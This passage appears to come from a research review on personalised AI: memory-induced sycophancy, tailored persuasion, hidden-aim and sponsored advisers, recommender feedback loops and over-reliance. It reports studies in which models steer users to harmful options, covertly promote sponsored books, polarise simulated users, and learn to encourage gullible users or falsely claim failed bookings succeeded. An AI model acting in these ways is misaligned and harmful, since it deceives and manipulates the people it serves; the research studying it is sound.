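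Changing what the system stores worked better. Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0 and checked whether the model could still answer questions about past conversations.

| Version of Mem0 | Sycophancy on moral questions | Correct answers about past conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| With a warning that memories may be mistaken | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| With the assistant's messages included in extraction | 20.3% | 75.2% |
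| With summaries of the conversation instead of notes | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The summaries were about as short as ordinary notes, so the improvement did not come from giving the model more text. A summary could record that the physician thought A was safe for weak kidneys and that the assistant disagreed. But the system could not update old summaries, which could start to contradict each other over months of use. Including the assistant's messages also caused confusion, because the notes often attributed its corrections to the user. Personalisation requires the model both to recall a fact correctly and to use it well.

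Ning and colleagues' method, MemAdapter, keeps every memory but limits what each one may influence. The model first generates different tasks in which a memory might come up and identifies when it would mislead. It then compares these cases with the actual question and writes an instruction for using the memory. Finally, it writes an answer and checks it against the instructions. For the physician, the instruction might allow her preference for A to affect how the assistant explains the options, but not which drug it recommends.

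With GPT-5.6 Sol, MemAdapter raised average accuracy on MemSyco-Bench for all five memory systems tested, from 85% to 89% for simple retrieval and from 47% to 87% for the weakest system. But with three of the systems, the model became 4 to 9 points worse at tailoring answers, and with the other two it became 1 to 3 points better. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether stored beliefs influence answers that should be neutral. MemAdapter cut DeepSeek-V4-Flash's failure rate on it from 77–82% to 51–59%, so the model still failed more than half the time.

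## Does tailored advice steer people more than generic advice?

A sycophantic assistant adjusts its answer to match the user's opinion, but an assistant can also steer the user towards an answer that someone else has chosen. For example, if the maker of drug A paid for its promotion, a physician's AI assistant could use her distrust of new treatments to argue against drug B.

The worry that tailored advice steers people combines three questions that need different evidence: whether AI can change people's minds at all, whether tailoring makes it more persuasive, and whether the influence is hidden or harmful. The last doesn't depend on tailoring, because a generic advertisement can hide its purpose and a tailored reminder to take a medicine can be open and helpful.

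### AI can change minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model that argued for one side, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions about 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Among people who talked with GPT-4o, 36–42% of the effect remained a month later.

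*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders. The average difference in persuasiveness was close to zero (an effect size of 0.02), although results varied a lot between studies. Only one of the 12 estimates involved a personalised AI, so the analysis can't show what tailoring adds.

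### What does tailoring add?

The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes studies with mixed results. In 2024 Matz and colleagues found that ChatGPT's messages were generally more persuasive when they matched the reader's psychological profile. The advantage varied with the subject and the personality trait, and it remained when readers knew that an AI had written the message. But in an experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, GPT-4 tailored political messages to as many as nine personal attributes, and these did no better on average than a well-written generic message.

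The most widely quoted positive result comes from an experiment led by Francesco Salvi, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024). Participants debated online against a person or GPT-4, and some of these opponents were given personal information about the participant. The main result was that GPT-4 with personal data had 81.2% higher odds of persuasion than human debaters. This figure mixes the effect of tailoring with the effect of replacing a person with an AI. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) instead cites it as the advantage over a persuader without personal data.

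Since the figure refers to odds, it would raise a 30% chance of persuasion to about 44%, not 54%.

In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked 400 people to compare AI-written and human-written advertisements, both tailored to personality traits. People chose the AI's version 51.1% of the time. This suggests that AI can write tailored advertisements about as well as people can, but it doesn't show that tailored advertisements work better than generic ones.

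Hackenburg and colleagues compared tailored and generic advice on a very large scale, using three ways of tailoring. The simplest added a participant's first rating and their reasons for it to the model's prompt. The second trained models on conversations that included participants' details, such as age, gender and party. The third used another model to pick, from at least 12 possible replies, the one most likely to persuade that person.

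On average, tailoring added 0.43 points on the 100-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point. Several other changes mattered more:

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Tailoring to the person | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computing power in training (estimate) | 1.59 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

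The researchers compared an instruction to use facts with a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The instruction to use facts worked better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. Across the eight instructions they tested, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Many of the extra claims were wrong. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors probably didn't cause the extra persuasion, since telling another model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. Still, an assistant with no information about the physician could influence her more by giving a long list of claims, some of them false, than one that gave a few arguments chosen to suit her.

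### When the profile is wrong

Tailoring can also fail because it is based on wrong assumptions about the person. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested this in two experiments with 1,300 people in the United States. Each participant read six social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities, three written by GPT-4.5 and three by people, and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves.

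Two of the six posts were generic, and two matched the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity. The other two were written for someone very different. For instance, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see an appeal written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

In the first experiment, correctly tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, while wrongly tailored posts raised less. In the second, readers gave 13.7% of their 10-cent bonus to a correctly tailored post, 11.1% to a generic one and 11.0% to a wrongly tailored one. The gain from correct tailoring was about a quarter of a cent. The six charities were competing for the same bonus, so a gain for one could be a loss for another.

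The effect of a wrong profile was clearer in people's ratings of how persuasive the AI's posts were. In the second experiment, they rated the correctly tailored posts 4.93 out of 7, the generic ones 4.94 and the wrongly tailored ones 4.55. A system that identified the right profile 80% of the time would average 4.85, slightly below the generic posts, but it would average 13.2% on donations, above the generic posts. The wrong profiles in this study were wrong about almost everything, whereas an assistant with one outdated note would usually make a smaller mistake.

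### A choice with no right answer

The stock-ranking experiment by Rahman and colleagues is the strongest evidence that tailoring can change a decision. The researchers divided 240 participants into four groups of 60, whose advisers used style-based personalisation, context-based personalisation, both or neither. For each form of tailoring, this two-by-two design let them compare 120 people who had it with 120 who didn't.

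Style matching changed the manner of the advice, while context-based personalisation tied it to facts about the participant's life. The advisers otherwise worked the same way. They all ran on GPT-5.4, followed the same six-step argument and could use only the company facts that participants also had on their screens.

The researchers measured how far apart two rankings were by adding up how many places each stock would have to move:

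distance = Σ |position in one ranking − position in the other|

Suppose a participant starts with the order C, B, A and the adviser argues for A, B, C. Stocks A and C are each two places from where the adviser ranks them and B is in the same place, so the distance is 4, the maximum. If the participant ends with B, A, C, the distance falls to 2, which counts as a movement of 2 towards the adviser.

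| | Without context | With context | Without style | With style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% | 40.8% | 53.3% |
| Average movement towards the AI | 0.98 | 1.48 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1–7) | 4.46 | 5.20 | 4.79 | 4.86 |
| Thought the AI's ranking was right (1–7) | 5.38 | 5.42 | 5.46 | 5.35 |

On average, participants started 2.65 away from the adviser's ranking. They closed about 56% of that gap with context-based personalisation, compared with 37% without it. Personalisation roughly doubled the odds of a larger shift, whatever cutoff is used to separate larger shifts from smaller ones.

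Style-based personalisation had no detectable effect on decisions. More people with a style-matched adviser changed their ranking, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. They also moved no closer to the adviser's ranking. They noticed the style matching much less than other participants noticed the personal facts, so a more obvious match might have a larger effect.

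Neither form of tailoring detectably changed what people thought of the AI's quality, correctness, intelligence, likeability or trustworthiness, or their willingness to use it again. A company that tracked only user satisfaction would therefore have missed the effect of the personal facts. Participants with context-based personalisation did report feeling more influenced, but it still influenced them.

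The researchers chose three comparably attractive companies and gave participants a case for and against each, so no ranking was more correct than another. Participants' first rankings included all six possible orders. In every group, the researchers assigned each order to the adviser ten times, regardless of the participant's own ranking.

A participant who changed their ranking was therefore neither correcting a mistake nor making one, so the experiment can't show whether tailored advice leads to better or worse investments. It does show that tailoring helped move people towards a ranking that had nothing to do with them. The adviser had to use the same facts about a 60-year-old nurse to explain why its assigned order suited her, whether that order was A, B, C or C, B, A. A good financial adviser would instead use her age and income to decide what to recommend.

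The physician can check her AI assistant's advice against the trial of drug B. Without the trial, the assistant could likewise use almost any fact about her practice to support either drug.

### Why do the results conflict?

The stock experiment may be consistent with the tiny effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found, because the two teams measured influence differently. A ranking can change after a very small change in opinion. Someone who rates two companies 61 and 60 out of 100 needs to adjust those ratings by only a couple of points to swap their order.

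Rahman and colleagues also asked participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to invest in each company. After the conversation, the gap between the adviser's first and last choices had shifted in the adviser's favour by 27.6 points with context-based personalisation and 27.4 without it. Tailoring therefore made no detectable difference to investors either, on a scale like the one in the political experiments. It may have changed close decisions without making people much keener on the adviser's favourite. The stock experiment was also far too small to detect an effect of half a point.

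The two teams defined tailoring somewhat differently. In the simplest version of the political experiment, it meant giving the model the participant's opinion and the reasons for it. In the stock experiment, even the untailored advisers had this information, and context-based personalisation added facts about the person's life. Those facts may matter more to an investment than to many political questions.

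The political models could also bring in new evidence, the most effective tactic tested. The stock advisers could use only the facts on the screen, so linking those facts to someone's life was one of the few ways they had to strengthen their argument.

Together, the experiments suggest that tailoring adds little to a capable AI's persuasiveness when it argues about politics and can choose which facts to use. Tailoring may add more when someone is choosing between nearly equal options and the AI knows facts about their life that seem relevant. The evidence for this larger effect comes mainly from one experiment, in which people made hypothetical investments straight after a conversation of up to ten minutes.

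### Advisers with hidden aims

The stock advisers presented their assigned rankings as their own judgement, but no ranking was harmful. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested advisers that secretly worked against the user. In the study, 233 people discussed imaginary problems with GPT-4o. Some chose a product, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, while others decided how to handle a problem such as a conflict with a friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful products included one that might not exist and one with a low initial price but costly subscription fees.

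A neutral adviser was instructed to help the user. A second adviser had a hidden aim. Its prompt assigned 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option and none if the user picked the good one. A third had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

| Switched to a harmful option | Neutral adviser | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
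| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 35.8% with the neutral adviser and 62.3% with the adviser that had a hidden aim, but the gap is large either way. Giving the adviser a list of tactics as well did not lead more people to switch, but it may have made the aim easier to notice. Among people making purchases, 28.9% of those with that adviser mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those whose adviser had only a hidden aim. Most people still found both advisers helpful.

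All three advisers in this experiment, including the neutral one, received the user's personality test scores. The two with hidden aims also had instructions to consider the user's vulnerabilities. The results therefore show how much harm a hidden aim can do, but not how much the personality data contributed.

### Adapting to a person's heartbeat

An adviser can also use people's data without their knowledge. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people wear a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two of the conversations, the model received the measurements before each reply. Participants learned this only halfway through the session.

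Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, participants moved towards the chatbot's opinion 53% of the time when it had the measurements and 26% when it didn't. After the researchers told participants about the sensing, the gap in ratings shrank to 0.33 points. Knowing about the sensing may not have caused the drop, because these conversations always came last.

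The experiment doesn't establish that the chatbot interpreted people's physiological measurements correctly. Whenever it had the measurements, its prompt also told it to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. It then asked fewer questions, with question marks in 68% of its replies, compared with 92% without the measurements. A more assertive chatbot might seem more persuasive regardless of the listener's physical state. Researchers could separate the effect of assertiveness from that of correct interpretation by keeping the instructions and giving the chatbot another person's measurements.

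### Advertising inside the answer

Companies have an obvious reason to give an assistant aims that serve the company. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive after the study. The researchers treated a randomly selected fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

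| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

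The detection score is the share of the books each person named as promoted that really were sponsored, averaged across people. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero. Replacing the search engine with a chatbot did not significantly change what people chose. Instructing the chatbot to persuade had a very large effect, which the warning and labels did not significantly reduce. Hiding the intent to persuade made the chatbot less persuasive, but people still chose far more sponsored books than with the search engine, and few noticed the promotion.

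Warnings may work better in other settings. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on policy issues in which telling about 1,500 people that a chatbot was meant to persuade them reduced its influence.

It is less clear that the book buyers were worse off. Sponsored books were no worse on average than the others, because the researchers had picked them at random. When offered a dollar instead of their book, people who had talked with a persuasive chatbot kept the book about as often as everyone else. Once they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points. A real advertiser would not pick products at random and might pay most to promote those with the highest profit margins.

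Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that used personal data. It inferred a user's interests, personality and demographics from at most half an hour of conversation, then worked a product related to the topic into its answer. The researchers compared this chatbot, with and without labels on the advertisements, to one that had no advertisements.

The 179 participants found answers with unlabelled advertisements more credible and helpful than answers with none. Even when the advertisements were labelled, about half of users did not notice them. After the researchers explained what the chatbot had done, participants called the practice manipulative and intrusive. Each version of the chatbot had only about 30 users, according to the researchers' slides, *Ads that Talk Back*. No participant saw untargeted advertisements, so the study can't show whether targeting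 made a difference. Salvi and colleagues did not vary the use of personal data either.

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly bringing in revenue at a rate of about $100 million a year, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). *LLMAdBench* (2026) cites OpenAI and Perplexity as examples of companies that leave the chatbot's answer unchanged and show the advertisement separately. This format is closer to the neutral placement in the book experiment, which had little effect, than to the persuasive chatbot.

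Language models often promote a product in their answers if the company running them asks. *Just Ask for a Table* describes an earlier test of 23 models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after a gentle instruction to favour it. In the paper's own tests of twelve models, a short request from the user for a comparison table was enough to stop the models from recommending the sponsored option.

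## Can a recommender change the preferences it learns from?

A recommender system could change what people want without anyone intending it, because it learns from behaviour that it has already influenced. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a loop in which people's choices become training data, the trained system influences their next choices, and those choices train the next version.

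Suppose a physician's literature alert starts to show her more papers about drug A, and she opens more of them. Her preference may have changed, so that she would now pick papers about A from any list. Her opportunities may have changed, because the list now contains little else. Or the alert may now match an interest in A that she always had. Her clicks could look the same in all three cases. To detect a changed preference, researchers could offer her the same balanced list before and after the alert changed, and see whether she chose differently.

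A recommender can change what people are offered more easily than it can change what they like. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a Netflix experiment in which researchers showed certain categories, such as unscripted programmes, more often for five weeks, with about a million users in each of eight groups. If people watch more of a category while it fills more of their screen, that alone doesn't show that they have come to like it more.

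### A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied the loop on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In spring 2022, 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For about a week, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost ended for each user once one of the videos appeared in their feed.

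Late-night use rose by 14.75% compared with the control group, and total use by 2.18%. In the eighth week after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

The researchers think the platform had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity content, and that these users' responses to the reminder corrected the estimate. In the following weeks, the system gave more of the feed to categories popular with the same audience, such as games and anime. Use of live streams, which the boosted system does not recommend, stayed the same.

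The data don't fully rule out a change in the users. People also became more likely to watch whatever the system recommended, in almost every category. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better matching, but they acknowledge that the celebrities may have made people fonder of the platform. Users could also have formed a new habit of staying up late even if the recommendations improved. The researchers expected the largest effect on celebrity recommendations among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit that pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

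### Why a system might shift tastes

Engineers often model a series of recommendations as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, which depends on the old state and the action. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add the person's preferences to this model:

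P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Here s is the outside situation, such as which articles are available, and a is the recommendation. The symbol θ stands for the person's preferences, along with any beliefs and moods that affect their judgements. The formula gives the probability of the next situation, s′, and the next preferences, θ′. Since θ′ can depend on a, the recommendation can change what the person wants.

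The reward also depends on θ, because the same article can appeal to someone in June and bore them in July. A system that maximises total engagement tries to make this sum as large as possible:

total = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

Each term uses the preferences the person has at that moment, θₜ, including any that the system helped to create.

For example, a reader of a hypothetical news app prefers local news to political commentary, but she would develop a taste for commentary after a month of it. The table shows her chance of clicking on a recommended article.

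| | First month | Second month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local news, which serves her present taste | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Commentary, which shifts her taste | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

A short-sighted system maximises only the current month's clicks. It recommends local news in the first month because 0.6 is more than 0.4, and again in the second because the reader's taste hasn't changed. A system that maximises total clicks recommends commentary because changing her taste produces more clicks, even though nobody instructed it to do so.

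The result depends on how much weight the system gives later clicks. If it multiplies the second month's clicks by a discount factor γ, commentary has the higher total when 0.4 + 0.9γ > 0.6 + 0.6γ, that is, when γ is above two-thirds.

Making every system short-sighted would not solve the problem. Clickbait gets the next click but makes people trust later recommendations less, and a short-sighted system does not account for that loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer time horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A longer horizon can therefore discourage clickbait while rewarding another kind of harmful influence.

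### Early simulations

Researchers first tested this incentive on simulated users, whose preferences they could observe directly. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise reward. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle and designed the simulation so that users with certain tastes were more predictable, and so easier to satisfy.

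| System | Engagement | Value by users' initial tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-sighted, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-sighted system drove users towards one of the predictable tastes. It got the most engagement, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial tastes. The short-sighted system pushed users in the same direction, though less strongly.

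The penalty favoured recommendations that would also have suited users' initial tastes and the tastes they would have developed "naturally", which the researchers approximated by giving users random recommendations. It protected users' initial tastes but reduced the long-sighted system's engagement by about 30%, a loss that many companies would be reluctant to accept. The researchers had chosen a setting in which shifting tastes would increase engagement, so the simulation shows that the problem is possible but not how common it is.

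Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a system that recommended 30 political news articles to each user from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. They assumed that seeing an article from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side later.

The system learned to exploit this rule. It first tested which side a user was on, then mostly recommended articles from the opposing side, and in the second half of the session recommended articles from the user's own side. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Showing a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one therefore lost 0.3 expected clicks, which the system could recover as the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles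 rose towards the simulation's limit of 75%. The system mostly gave centrists what they already liked, because the rule gave it no way to polarise them.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering". They define a system as exploiting user tampering if it makes a recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences. In their simulation, tampering brought almost no extra clicks. A simple system that recommended at random for the first ten articles, then stuck to the source with the best results, got about as many. Yet the learning system settled on the polarising strategy each time the researchers repeated its training. The simulation used five types of user and one assumed rule, so it can't show whether a real news feed would do the same.

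### Learning whom to manipulate

A language model can win approval in more ways than a news feed because it writes its own answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round, they collected new ratings of the latest version and trained it again.

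In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or violence. Most rewarded sound advice, but some rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users while still advising everyone else appropriately. It identified them from details in the prompt, such as hints that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The researchers report that the targeting also emerged when the prompt did not mention gullibility.

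The model only had to learn which users would approve of a harmful answer; it could do this without changing anyone's preferences. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who did enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the risks. The researchers call this setting unrealistic.

The researchers' attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. A chatbot that booked travel had learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. When the researchers filtered out training conversations that another model judged harmful, the chatbot stopped lying but started talking users out of booking. Adding safety examples to the therapy chatbot's training improved its scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce its harmful behaviour.

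Those tests would also miss targeting, because general questions can't reveal behaviour that appears only with certain people. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after this kind of training. But language models simulated all the users, so the experiments show what such ratings would teach a model but don't measure how many real people would give them.

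Later research addresses related questions. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) examines how users who can only rate a model's answers could deliberately abuse the loop. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) study models that compete for audiences. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India on public policy, finance and health. It measures how often models use manipulative tactics and whether the tactics work. These questions are separate from whether training on user ratings produces the tactics.

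### The lock-in hypothesis

The loop could also affect a whole population. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with added authority and then learn the strengthened beliefs, until a false belief becomes very hard to correct.

In their mathematical model, one AI and a group of users estimate an unknown number. Each user collects private evidence and also hears the AI's estimate, which combines everyone's opinions. Users treat that estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinions, so they count those opinions twice. The group locks in a false belief if:

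(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

N is the number of participants including the AI, λ₁ is the AI's trust in each user, and λ₂ is each user's trust in the AI. A trust of 1 means giving the other party's opinion as much weight as its stated confidence warrants. Above the threshold, repeated counting of early opinions outpaces new evidence, so new evidence never corrects early errors.

With 100 users, both kinds of trust need only exceed 0.1 for a false belief to lock in. With one user, λ₁ × λ₂ must exceed 1. A physician and an assistant that learned only from her would therefore lock in a false belief only if at least one of them gave the other's opinion more weight than its stated confidence warranted. At the same level of trust, lock-in is easier in the model when people share one AI than when each person has a separate one. However, Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less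 weight as a group grows. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users.

The researchers then had 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano play people with opinions on four topics, such as population decline. The copies repeatedly consulted an AI "authority" that summarised the group's opinions. On every topic, opinions converged near one extreme. But the copies received no new evidence that could have changed their opinions, and they may defer to an authority more readily than people do.

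The team analysed 837,989 real conversations from WildChat, a record of chats on a site that offered ChatGPT's models. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Over time, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, which fits the hypothesis. In a stricter analysis of the most active 1% of users, all six estimates pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant.

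These results are suggestive at best. Something else may have changed on the same dates, and the models may not have been trained on these conversations. A narrower range of ideas doesn't mean people's beliefs were false or had become fixed. The study also did not vary personalisation.

### What has happened in deployed systems?

Parts of the loop clearly operate in deployed systems. The sleep reminders affected recommendations and use for weeks, and X's algorithm had a lasting effect through the accounts it led people to follow. Developers also retrain language models on user feedback, and *LLM Hypnosis* cites a 2025 disclosure in which OpenAI identified sycophancy as a risk of doing so.

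But none of these studies found a deployed recommender shifting people's tastes to earn more engagement, or a deployed assistant singling out susceptible users. That is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because companies seldom publish the data outsiders would need to check. Pedreschi and colleagues explain that researchers would need to know, for each round of the feedback loop, what the system recommended, how people responded and how the company used those responses in retraining.

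### Which preferences should count?

Even with perfect data, someone would have to decide which changes in preference are harmful. Suppose commentary is worth 0.4 to the news reader in either month by her original taste, and 0.9 by her later taste. The better course then depends on whether it is judged by her original taste or her later one.

| Taste used to judge both months | Local news | Commentary |
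|---|---|---|
| Her original taste | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Her taste at the time | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Her taste at the end | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Judging recommendations by the reader's final taste gives the system the strongest reason to change her taste, because she will then approve of everything that changed it. Judging by her original taste protects her from this but could hold her to views she has good reason to abandon. The numbers in the table can't show which standard is right, because they would be the same for a physician who at first found trials of drug B dull and came to value them as she learned more.

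Serving a person's original preferences can also make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served only his original ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him one.

They compare eight rules for choosing which preferences count, and find that each either permits unwelcome influence or is too restrictive. Their most cautious rule lets a system act only if none of the person's possible selves would prefer that it did nothing. If those selves disagree strongly, the system may be unable to act at all.

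The difficulty remains even if people are asked what they want on reflection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a model trained to promote users' wellbeing would have to weigh what they want in the moment against what they say they want after more thought. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends whose preferences are changing, even without a theory of which preferences should count.

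## Do people rely too much on advice tailored to them?

An assistant will give some wrong advice whichever preferences it serves, and the harm depends on whether people follow it. To measure over-reliance, researchers need to know what a person would have decided alone, what the AI advised and which of the two was right, information that trust ratings don't include.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is something people do. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that either can occur without the other. A customer might distrust a bank adviser but still follow the advice because they think it is the best available. In the interview study *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students doubted AI's accuracy, especially in mathematics, but used it anyway because no expert was available at 2 a.m.

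People's own ratings of how much they rely on an AI are a weak guide to how much they actually do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how much people followed the AI's recommendations.

Following advice is not a fault in itself. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and argue that researchers should separate mere reliance from appropriate reliance, which means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Counting how often people agree with the AI is not enough to measure reliance, because they might have given the same answer without it. Researchers therefore often ask people for an answer, show them the advice, and then let them change their answer.

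Schemmer and colleagues use two measures based on this design:

relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = times the person held firm ÷ cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

For example, suppose someone answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers. Alone, they get 70 right, while the AI gets 80. They agree with the AI on 70 questions (60 right and 10 wrong) and keep those answers. Of the other 30, only the AI is right on 20 and only the person is right on 10. The table compares untailored advice with two possible effects of tailoring. All the counts are invented.

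| | Untailored advice | Tailoring makes the person defer more | Tailoring helps the person judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched when only the AI was right | 15 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Held firm when only the person was right | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Relative AI reliance | 75% | 90% | 90% |
| Relative self-reliance | 40% | 20% | 70% |
| Total switches | 21 | 26 | 21 |
| Final right answers | 79 | 80 | 85 |

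Untailored advice raises the person's score from 70 to 79, although they give up a right answer six times. If tailoring makes them defer more, their score rises by one more point but their over-reliance gets worse. If tailoring helps them judge the advice, they score higher than either they or the AI would alone. The total number of switches is 21 both with untailored advice and with tailoring that helps, so this improvement can't be detected from the total.

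In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing an AI's verdict. For about half of them, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict. Average trust was almost the same with the highlighting (4.40 out of 7) as without it (4.45), but relative AI reliance was higher with it (38.9% against 29.6%), a borderline significant difference. Relative self-reliance hardly differed (69.5% with highlighting and 71.9% without). Measuring trust alone would not have revealed the change in reliance. The experiment did not vary whether the advice was personalised.

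Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agree, which is a problem for studying tailored advice because a sycophantic assistant agrees too often. Suppose the untailored assistant in the example learns the person's opinions and endorses their wrong answer to 8 of the 20 questions that only the AI got right. If the person switches on 9 of the remaining 12, relative AI reliance stays at 75% and relative self-reliance at 40%, but the final score falls from 79 to 73. The measures would also leave out the physician's decision if she chose drug A for the patient with weak kidneys and her assistant agreed.

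The measures also require people to answer before seeing the advice, but many people consult an assistant before they have formed a view. 20 of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed recruited novices, so their results may not apply to clinicians.

### Why tailoring could raise or lower reliance

People may rely more on tailored advice because it feels relevant and familiar, which they may take as a sign that its source is trustworthy. They may also check it less, because they can skip the step of working out whether general advice fits their own case, which is when they might notice a mistake. If tailoring makes the advice better, though, following it more often is reasonable.

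Tailoring could instead reduce reliance. An assistant that mentions personal details may seem intrusive or make people suspect it is trying to persuade them. People may also read advice about their own situation more closely because it matters to them.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested some of these possibilities with 407 people in the UK. Participants read about an invented city where experts recommended a budget for the risks of a new flood barrier. They decided whether to approve it, discussed it with an AI assistant that argued against the experts, then decided again. The assistant always made the same arguments, but for half of the participants it explained them with analogies from the person's work, studies or hobbies. The researchers also varied whether its tone was neutral or warm, with greetings, praise and emojis.

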